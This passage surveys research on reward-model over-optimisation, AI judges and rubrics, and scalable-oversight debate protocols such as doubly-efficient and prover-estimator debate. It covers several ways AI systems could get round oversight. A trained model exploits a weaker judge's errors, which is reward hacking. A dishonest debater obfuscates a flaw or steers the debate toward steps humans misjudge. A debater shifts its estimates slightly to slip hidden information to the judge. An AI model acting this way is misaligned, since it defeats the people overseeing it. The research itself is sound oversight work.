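Both sets of experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its judge, and treat the judge as always right. Gao and colleagues say their results leave out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between people's labels and what they really want. The hurried votes for patch A are an example of this mismatch.

### What the remedies can fix

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than those trained without it, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty can still keep a system from going far past the point where the gold score peaks, if developers know roughly where that point is.

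Another remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, known as an *ensemble*. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including one with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate" in its title. The best-of-16 calculation suggests why ensembles help only partly. With equal spreads of quality and error, one reward model gives an average quality of 1.25. Averaging the scores of five models raises this to 1.61 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.40 if half of the error variance is common to all five. If they all make the same errors, average quality stays at 1.25. Models trained on the same hasty reviews will share whatever mistakes the reviewers had in common.

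Developers can also collect fresh judgments as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting a total distance d into k rounds:

extra gold score = b d log k

Four rounds would add about 1.4bd. This figure is calculated, not measured experimentally, and assumes that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Fresh judgments can correct a reward model that has drifted away from its judges, such as one that overrates very long answers. They help less when the judges are fooled. Wen and colleagues' reviewers gave fresh judgments of the trained models' outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones than before. Training again on those judgments would probably reinforce the problem. Longer reviews or help from AI judges could address it more directly.

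Developers could also stop at "good enough", as Simon's house seller does. In the example with the trick, suppose the system delivers the first output that scores at least 2. It will need about 42 attempts on average, and about 4% of the outputs it delivers will contain the trick. The average quality of delivered outputs will be 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the best of 1,000. But if the threshold were 5, the average quality would be close to zero, because almost nothing without the trick scores that highly. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if errors have sufficiently heavy tails and are independent of quality, the average quality of acceptable outputs falls back to that of the starting model as the threshold rises.

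*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models with a method called SITAlign, which adjusts the probabilities of possible next words as the model writes, without retraining it. It maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected scores for others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. The researchers justify the thresholds with a test in which harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses scoring above −12 to be harmless, so pushing the score much higher seemed unnecessary.

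With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign beat a method that maximises a weighted mix of objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness, while meeting its harmlessness threshold. The weighted method did better on harmlessness. These results show that thresholds can improve the trade-off between objectives, but not whether they reduce over-optimisation. Once the harmlessness score passes the threshold, SITAlign may optimise it less, but it still maximises helpfulness, so it could favour answers that only look helpful.

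## Can AI judges replace or extend costly human judgment?

Developers can also use a language model as a judge, which can review every output and repeat a review as often as they will pay for it. People then write principles or a scoring rubric that describe what makes an output good, rather than comparing outputs one pair at a time, and the AI judge applies that text to each output.

A rubric for the two patches might give 60% of the marks for correctness, 25% for ease of maintenance and 15% for readability. Someone chooses those weights once, instead of inferring them from thousands of reviewers' votes. The judge still has to find the fault in patch A before it can deduct marks for it.

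### From a constitution to rubrics written on the spot

The best-known early version is *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, a model reads two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model for harmlessness, and the rest of the training works as it does with human comparisons. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

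People wrote those principles by hand. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, the judge writes its own principles for each question. The researchers first tested whether principles help, using difficult chat comparisons. GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It scored 77.8% when given only the principles that had led to the right choice. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. Good principles therefore help, but filtering them required knowing the right answer to each question, which nobody knows for a new one. So DeepSeek trained the judge to write better principles.

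In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge that first classifies the task. For a maths or coding problem, it writes its own solution and compares both answers with it. For a chat question, it writes a weighted rubric and justifies the weights. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave 40% to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness. It then rejected one answer partly on the grounds that vision loss is "not typical" of the disease. An earlier version of the judge had not weighted accuracy separately and preferred that answer.

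Chen and colleagues present this as a success, and the new rubric is clearly better. But one of the reasons for the verdict is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. A judge can have a sensible rubric and still lack the medical knowledge to apply it. Also, when a judge writes a new rubric for every question, nobody approves the rubric's weights.

### Spending more on each judgment

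An ordinary reward model uses about the same amount of computation on every answer of a given length, and running it again gives the same score. A *generative reward model* writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer, so developers can use more computation on a judgment by letting the model write for longer, or by sampling several judgments and combining them.

DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter judge writes principles and a critique, then scores each answer from 1 to 10. With more computation, developers can sample many judgments in parallel and add up the scores. With 32 samples, totals run from 32 to 320, so the judge can separate two answers that would both get a 7 in a single judgment. Because some samples contain poor principles or careless critiques, DeepSeek trained a second model to predict whether a judgment is correct, and counts only the half of the judgments that this model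 rates highest.

| Judgments sampled | Overall score, adding all of them | Overall score, adding the better-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The scores summarise accuracy across several collections of comparisons. Most of the gain comes from the first eight samples, and eight samples with guidance beat 32 without it. The improvement from 67.9 to 72.8 slightly overstates the benefit, because a single judgment scores 69.9 if the judge always writes its most probable next word instead of sampling. On one collection, RewardBench, 32 unguided samples did about as well as a judge with 671 billion parameters.

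*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that compares two answers at a time. To choose among eight, developers can run a knockout tournament, which takes 7 comparisons, or compare every pair, which takes 28. On a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.0% accuracy with the tournament and 90.3% with ratings calculated from pairwise comparisons, so the extra comparisons improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

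Letting the judge write for longer also seems to help. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge with five token limits, doubling from 512 to 8,192, and tested each version with the limit it had trained under. Average accuracy on three benchmarks trended clearly upward as the limit increased. *Reward Reasoning Model* also reports that longer reasoning improved accuracy for judges of three sizes. But long reasoning isn't enough by itself. DeepSeek tested its general reasoning model, R1, on 300 comparisons, and it did worse than a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained specifically to judge.

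### When judging beats generating more

Computation spent on judging could instead pay for more answers to choose from. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) estimates the cost of either as

cost = number of parameters × number of tokens

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model writes a 1,000-token answer and a 7-billion-parameter judge writes 3,000 tokens about it. If we measure compute as parameters times tokens, the answer takes 70 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 7 × 10¹³ and the judgment takes 7 × 10⁹ × 3,000 = 2.1 × 10¹³. Judging adds 30% to the compute for each candidate, and generating and judging eight candidates takes 7.28 × 10¹⁴ in total.

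The 30% depends heavily on the judge. The other rows below are invented variations, with the same generator and 3,000 tokens for every judgment.

| Judge | Cost added to each candidate | Unjudged candidates for the price of eight judged ones |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one judgment | 30% | 10 |
| 32 billion parameters, one judgment | 137% | 19 |
| 7 billion parameters, ten steps judged separately | 300% | 32 |
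| 32 billion parameters, ten steps judged separately | 1,371% | 118 |

The study compared reasoning judges choosing from up to eight candidates with direct judges, which score without writing anything, choosing from up to 64. Three models generated the candidates for seven sets of problems, mostly in maths and code. Without any selection, 38.2% of answers were correct. The best direct judge, with 72 billion parameters, raised this to 50.6% by choosing from 64 candidates. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge that combined a verdict on the whole answer with verdicts on each step reached 52.0% with only eight. The 1.4-point lead is small compared with the reported uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude that the reasoning judge did as well with eight candidates as the direct judge did with 64.

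Giving a weak judge more candidates can make results worse, which is another example of over-optimisation. One direct judge scored 40.2% when choosing between two answers but 35.5% when choosing from 64, which is worse than taking the first answer. The reasoning judges kept improving up to eight candidates, the most they were given.

Careful judging is a poor use of effort when there are few candidates to choose from, because it can't help if none of them is correct. The reasoning judge reached 44.4% with two candidates, while the best direct judge reached 45.4% with four.

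### What the extra computation buys

The strongest evidence that more computation can bring an AI judge closer to a considered judgment comes from maths. In one test, people had marked the first faulty step, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions, and the judge had to find the same step. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 75.5 out of 100 when it reviewed each solution once. It scored 78.6 when it reviewed each step separately, and 82.8 when it also took a majority of eight votes on each step. The last method needs about 60 judgments per solution. On the easiest problems, reviewing steps separately lowered the score from 83.9 to 80.3.

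For other kinds of question, the gains are less consistent. *Reward Reasoning Model* trained a comparison judge on the same data to answer immediately, which isolates the effect of reasoning.

| RewardBench category | Answers immediately | Reasons first | Reasons first, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 96.1% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
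| Difficult chat | 85.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |

Reasoning removed most of the errors on reasoning tasks but added errors on difficult chat, which voting barely reduced. Other results are more favourable to reasoning. On a test of qualities such as clarity and formality, the reasoning judge agreed with people 78.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the judge that answered immediately. Chen and colleagues also found that training with reasoning beat training on answers alone by 7 points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, though by only half a point on RewardBench.

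On multiple-choice questions in economics, engineering and law, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 58.3% with eight candidate responses, compared with 55.1% for the best direct judge with 64. But on law questions answered by the larger of the two generators, the reasoning judge scored 47.5%, below a direct judge's 51.0%. All these questions have answer keys, so the results provide little evidence of how well the judges would assess essays or advice.

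Where no answer key exists, "accuracy" usually means agreement with human labels, and those labels may themselves be quick judgments. Suppose hurried reviewers pick the better patch 65% of the time. An AI judge that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on

0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 63.5%

of pairs. A judge that had learned to copy the reviewers perfectly would agree on 100% of pairs and be right on 65%. The benchmark would rank the copy far above the better judge.

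Training has the same weakness. All three of these generative judges receive a reward of +1 for choosing the answer labelled as better and −1 otherwise. For about 180,000 of the 420,000 comparisons that trained the Reward Reasoning Model, the label came from automatically checking answers, so a judge that reasons well gets a higher reward. Another 80,000 labels came from GPT-4o, so training on them passes on that model's preferences. If a label records a hasty vote for patch A, training rewards any reasoning that ends by choosing A.

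Chen and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write example judgments for their judge to learn from. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, so they gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty reasoning and the label recorded as correct, and asked for new reasoning that led to that label. This works well if the label is right. If the labeller chose carelessly and got it wrong, the judge learns to defend the mistake with reasoning that looks careful.

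An AI judge can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons. A judge that has learned to trace code on problems with known answers may also trace it when reviewing patches that people labelled in ten minutes, but it is still unclear how far that skill carries over to questions without answer keys.

### Biases that judges learn

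AI judges can also favor a patch because it looks tidy. The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a judge notices small differences in content when style favors the worse answer. Chen and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter direct judge with the best average among those they tested was right 91.8% of the time at the easiest level and 44.8% at the hardest, worse than chance. Their best reasoning judge scored 89.5% and 76.7%. Reasoning seems to greatly reduce this bias, though the same judge still got about a quarter of the coding comparisons wrong.

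Some biases come from accidents in the data. Chen and colleagues found that in roughly 30% of a widely used set of preference comparisons, the rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the accepted answer lacked. A judge could have learned to look for the marker and ignore the content. The researchers removed these comparisons before training.

The order of the answers can also influence a judge. DeepSeek shuffles the answers before each sample so that these effects tend to cancel out. The prompt for the Reward Reasoning Model tells the judge to ignore order and length, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. In one of the main tests of that model, it judged each pair in only one randomly chosen order, so the test doesn't measure how often swapping the answers would change the verdict.

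A model can catch some of its own mistakes, because checking a solution can expose an error it made while writing it. In a small test on competition maths, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 50.0% of the problems correctly at the first attempt and up to 73.3% when it chose among eight of its own answers. However, a model that tends to flatter has no similar way to detect that its answers are too flattering.

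### Sending the hard cases to people

If AI judges are reliable on only some comparisons, developers can reserve human time for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest this as future work, with the AI judge requesting a human preference only when its existing rubrics don't cover a case. This applies the value-of-information rule to the choice between a human and an AI judge.

Suppose developers have 1,000 pairs of patches. An AI judge is confident about 800 pairs and judges 95% of those correctly, but it judges only 60% of the other 200 correctly. The figures are invented, and the human accuracies come from the earlier table of reviews.

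| Who judges | Human hours | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 0 | 88% |
| People read the 200 hard pairs closely, nine minutes each | 30 | 89% |
| People trace and test the 200 hard pairs, two hours each | 400 | 95% |
| People trace and test all 1,000 pairs | 2,000 | 95% |

Sending hard pairs to hurried reviewers achieves almost nothing. The saving is useful because it pays for two-hour reviews of the hard pairs.

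Developers need a way to tell which pairs are hard. Split votes among sampled judgments are one sign, and DeepSeek's second model estimates whether a judgment is sound. Reviewing each step separately can also help. When the step-by-step judges in the evaluation-time study approved every step, the final answer was usually right, with reported false positive rates of 3.8% and 3.5%. Their objections were less reliable. The researchers examined 90 solutions that the 7-billion-parameter judge had faulted despite their right answers, and found a real error in 44.4% of the flagged steps. A developer could therefore accept this judge's approvals and send its objections to a person.

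None of these signals can reveal that a judge is confidently wrong. If the judge prefers patch A in every sample because it is tidier, the vote is unanimous and no person reviews the pair. Developers can look for these mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the confident verdicts as well. Forty two-hour reviews would take 80 hours, and even if they found no mistakes, an error rate of up to about 7% would remain plausible. The checks have to continue during training because over-optimisation tends to make confident mistakes more common.

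## Can a person with little time judge a long computation?

AI judges can be confidently wrong, so people still have to check some of their verdicts, and a careful check may take hours. Three proposals from 2018 would use AI systems to shorten that work, each by splitting a judgment that is too large for a person into parts a person can judge.

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI system, each working on a smaller question. Developers train the system to produce the answers the person reached this way by itself, then use the improved system to help with harder questions. Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which trains assistants to do the smaller tasks involved in judging a larger one. For example, an assistant that writes test cases could help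 a reviewer judge patches, and those judgments could then train a system that writes patches.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Each system earns a reward for winning, so it has a reason to attack the weakest part of the other's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a code change, and this kind of debate would suit the reviewer of patch A. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The system that wrote the patch traces the function and cites the documentation of a library it calls. The critic replies that the installed version of the library differs from the documentation. The reviewer can check the version in a minute or so, instead of spending two hours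 tracing the code.

### One step in a million

Suppose a program goes through a million invoices to find out what a company spent on travel. At each step, it decides whether an invoice is for travel and, if so, adds the amount to a running total. An AI system called Alice claims the final total is $73,204,118. Another system, Bob, says this is wrong.

Alice states the running total after invoice 500,000. If Bob rejects that total, they dispute the first half of the computation. If he accepts it, they dispute the second half. They then repeat the procedure on that half. The disputed stretch always begins with a total that both accept and ends with one that Bob rejects.

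After 20 rounds the stretch is a single step, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Alice and Bob might agree on the total after invoice 731,442 but not after invoice 731,443. The person reads invoice 731,443, decides whether it is for travel and checks one addition. Checking all the invoices, at a minute each, would take about eight years of full-time work.

If Alice's final total is wrong, an honest Bob can always choose a half that contains an error, so he wins. If her total is right, an honest Alice wins because every step she has to defend is correct. The person saves time because the honest debater does the whole computation.

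### What the honest debater has to compute

The original proofs for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for the honest side. Let T be the number of steps in the computation, and l the length of the longest question that a step puts to a person. Leaving out constant factors, their theorem gives these costs:

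honest debater's work = T log T

judge's time = l log T

number of human judgments = a constant that doesn't grow with T

A theorem about debate shows that the honest debater wins even if the other has unlimited computing power. It relies on *cross-examination*, which lets each debater question copies of the other that can't communicate, so the judge needs to read only selected parts of the debate. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole computation, the other, Bob, points to a step, and the judge checks that step.

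People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also covers judgments that vary at random. In its example, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study, estimating a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

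The number of judgments is then proportional to K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on individual judgments:

change in the chance of a final yes ≤ K × largest change in the chance of a yes to any one question

A constant number of samples can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol samples the disputed judgment about 20 million times because it has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's stated probability. A proof with tighter constants might need far fewer samples. The theorem shows how the required resources grow with the length of a computation, but it isn't useful for budgeting them.

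The theorem also assumes that a person could check the entire argument given enough time. The argument may be longer than anyone would want to read, but its length can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and a person must be able to judge every step. For patch A, the system would have to document why each part of the code works. If it found the patch by a process it can't explain in such steps, the theorem offers no guarantee.

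*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. For a function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, log s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This count doesn't include the work of finding which bits to inspect.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the invoice debate, Bob wins because he can tell which half contains the error. A debater can't always do this. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. Both sides may know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can locate it.

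The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ranges does, but he has to guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones.

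Guessing is very unlikely to find a single wrong step in a long debate. If Bob had to guess at every round of the invoice debate, his chance of reaching that step would be about one in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so this problem isn't confined to number theory. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by requiring Alice to write out the full argument, but this loses the advantage of expanding only the disputed parts.

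### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then works as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
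3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives an answer to each subclaim, and the rule turns these into a 1 (true) or 0 (false) for the current claim.
5. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus p. If she said "too high", she earns p minus the result. Bob loses whatever she earns.
6. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, which starts from Bob's probability for it.

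In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. Rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in an error late in the debate gains more than she lost earlier. She also earns a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob says that exactly one of the subclaims is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice picks a range and has to say whether Bob's 90% probability that its subclaim is true is too low or too high. If a person could settle that subclaim directly, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten by saying "too low", for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so she could gain on average only by knowing where the factor is.

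Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average profit to a small amount, apart from the reward at the start. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits claims into a few subclaims at a time.

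An honest Alice faces a different restriction. Her argument must be *ρ-stable*, which means that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim's answer changes

however the errors in the subclaims are related. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 do, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50. A proof with 20 steps that are all necessary has ρ = 20.

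Without stability, a dishonest Bob can defeat a correct argument. Suppose all 20 steps of a proof are right. Bob says that exactly one is wrong and gives each a 5% chance of being the wrong one. His probabilities imply that the conclusion is false, yet each differs from the truth by only 5 percentage points. Alice therefore earns very little by challenging any of them, and the protocol would reject the proof. The guarantee against false arguments doesn't require stability, so instability makes the method less useful without making it less safe.

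The claim that patch A has no faults is unstable if it depends on every function being right. Overlapping tests could make it more stable, because no single test would decide the outcome. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check. Stability is also easy to define badly. The definition in an earlier preprint led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

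*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice gives the subclaims and her answers to them. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, Bob can prove it and win immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and they continue from that subclaim. If there are 66 supporting studies and the conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false subclaim, even without knowing which ones are false.

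Over d levels, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so a 95% chance of catching it could take about 3,000 debates, each ending in one human judgment. If each judgment takes a minute, that is about 50 hours of human work, compared with one minute if the flaw's location were known. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. In return for this extra work, their guarantee applies to every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only good results on average.

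### What else a winning argument can convey

Even when a debate produces the right verdict, a debater has some choice about how to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines this choice in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states a probability at each step. Bob can challenge her successfully only if an estimate is wrong by more than a set amount, so she can safely shift her estimates by less than that.

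Suppose Alice wants to reveal whether a claim that isn't part of the question is true. She can move every estimate slightly up if it is true and slightly down if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove that sufficiently small changes barely affect her chance of winning. Over many steps, however, the changes add up to reveal almost all the information about the claim. In their example, Alice debates whether a bridge is unsafe and proves that it is, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

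The earlier guarantees of a correct verdict still hold, but they don't restrict what else the judge comes to believe, and those beliefs could influence later judgments. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a series of small changes in the same direction. Checking 100 rounds together would let him detect a change about a tenth as large as he could in one round, but it would also give the judge more work. Their paper shows that the guarantees allow such behaviour, but it contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether trained debaters engage in it.

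### Debates in front of people and weaker AI judges

Experiments with language models have used much simpler debates, usually a few rounds of short arguments with no formal protocol for narrowing the dispute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about the story. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and the humans did better than the AI judges in every format.

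A judge who can't see the story can gain a lot from quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a judge answering alone and with *consultancy*, where a single AI system argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had no extra information.

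Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and several AI judges, using questions about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each topic.

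| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the one for Claude Sonnet 4. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Based on the percentages, only 92 people seem to have judged debates alone. That would put the 95% interval for their final accuracy at about 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The experiment provides only weak evidence that debate makes people reliable, though it is good evidence that debate can correct some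 mistaken beliefs.

The AI judges probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so debate could help them less and give them more reason to doubt a correct answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines whether debate gives better labels for training. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

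These experiments tested debaters that hadn't been trained to beat the judge they faced. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge scored answers without a critic, the trained model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed accurate and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. The researchers warn that without limits on the model and critic, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. These results, like the strongest ones for AI judges, come from maths, where answers are easy to check.

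### If the person misjudges the last step

In the theorems, human judgments define what is correct, so if people misjudge a step, the guarantees apply to the answer that follows from that mistake. Small errors have a limited effect when the final answer doesn't depend heavily on any one judgment. By the definition of K, if K = 1 and bias changes the chance of a yes by at most 2 percentage points on every question, the chance of a final yes changes by at most 2 points. But K can be as large as the number of steps, which makes this limit too loose to be useful.

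Large errors on a few questions are more dangerous, because a debater can steer the argument towards them. Suppose the person would wrongly approve a false entry for one invoice in every 10,000, and so would look 99.99% accurate on a random sample of invoices. Alice can then hide a false entry in any of about 100 of the million invoices. Bob finds it in 20 rounds, but the person approves it and Alice wins.

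The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether debate can still work when people answer some questions wrongly. Training could make this problem worse by rewarding debaters for finding those questions.

Using several judges, like averaging several reward models, does little to correct mistakes they all share. Results for AI panels in Carro and colleagues' study fit this pattern. Single-model panels didn't improve significantly when they grew from three judges to seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while single-model panels became slightly less accurate. The mixed panels also had different assigned personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of difference helped.

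## Can preferences be defined by a deliberation that nobody carries out?

Debate leaves people to judge the last disputed step, so a mistake they reliably make can decide the outcome. Developers could instead define an AI system's goal as whatever a person would conclude after thinking for as long as they needed under good conditions, and leave the system to estimate that conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *indirect normativity*. The executor of a will makes a similar estimate when asking what the dead person would have wanted.

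Defining preferences by a deliberation that nobody carries out takes the idea of considered judgment to an extreme. The person would have centuries to think instead of two hours, and the question may be what to do with the whole future.

### From ethics to AI

Moral philosophers had already used idealised judgment to define what is good for someone. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full, vivid knowledge of their situation and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so by Railton's definition clear fluids are good for him. Philosophers call theories of this kind *full-information accounts*.

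In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, and act where those wishes agree. *Normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

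In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended theories of this type to AI researchers because human values seem too complex to write down directly. But in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) warned that coherent extrapolated volition may be very difficult to implement.

### Christiano's definition, step by step

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal with mathematical precision. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI. His claim was that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. The definition has four steps:

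1. Researchers record detailed data about one person's brain. H is the model of that person that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. Many models fit any finite set of data, so the definition also needs a way to rank them, such as preferring shorter programs.
2. The simulated person gets access to T, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano explains that a mathematical description of a simple computer would be enough to specify T, as would a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.
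3. The person uses T however they like. Christiano expects them to start by building a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with, perhaps made up of copies of themselves and simulations of other people.
4. The process eventually outputs a number between 0 and 1. This number is the utility U, which the AI system tries to make as large as possible.

An AI system can affect the score that a fixed program outputs because the simulated people can use T to simulate the system and its surroundings, then base the score on what the system does. They could also give a high score only if the system replaces itself with a different kind of system that they have designed. The first system would then have a reason to build the replacement.

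This approach doesn't need a planner to separate the person's preferences from their mistakes. H contains all the person's biases, as Christiano's lookup table does, but the person has time to notice and correct them. The normative assumption is that the conclusion they reach this way defines their preferences.

Some details of the definition are hard to settle even in theory. For example, a person who accidentally starts an endless computation would never output anything. The definition could stop any computation that takes more than a million years, but Christiano wants the person to eventually be able to run computations of any length, and no general test can identify all the ones that never end.

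Christiano gives a shorter version of the idea in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

U′ lets developers postpone some difficult philosophical questions, such as how to define the expected value of an action, because the reflecting person can work them out. It may also be easier to define than U, since an action today is more familiar than an entire possible world. The person would still have to understand the action's consequences, but only as well as the AI system does, since consequences the system can't anticipate couldn't guide its choice.

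### Estimating a number that nobody can compute

No system could run this program, because its first step alone, a brute-force search for a model of a brain, would take far more computation than any physical computer could provide. The system can only reason about what the program would output.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Nobody could count those primes, but the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. The theorem doesn't settle whether the total is odd or even, and without some further insight, the best anyone can do is give each answer a probability of a half.

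A bounded system needs to assign reasonable probabilities like these to the results of computations it hasn't finished. Standard probability theory doesn't explain how, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so can't be uncertain about the number of primes.

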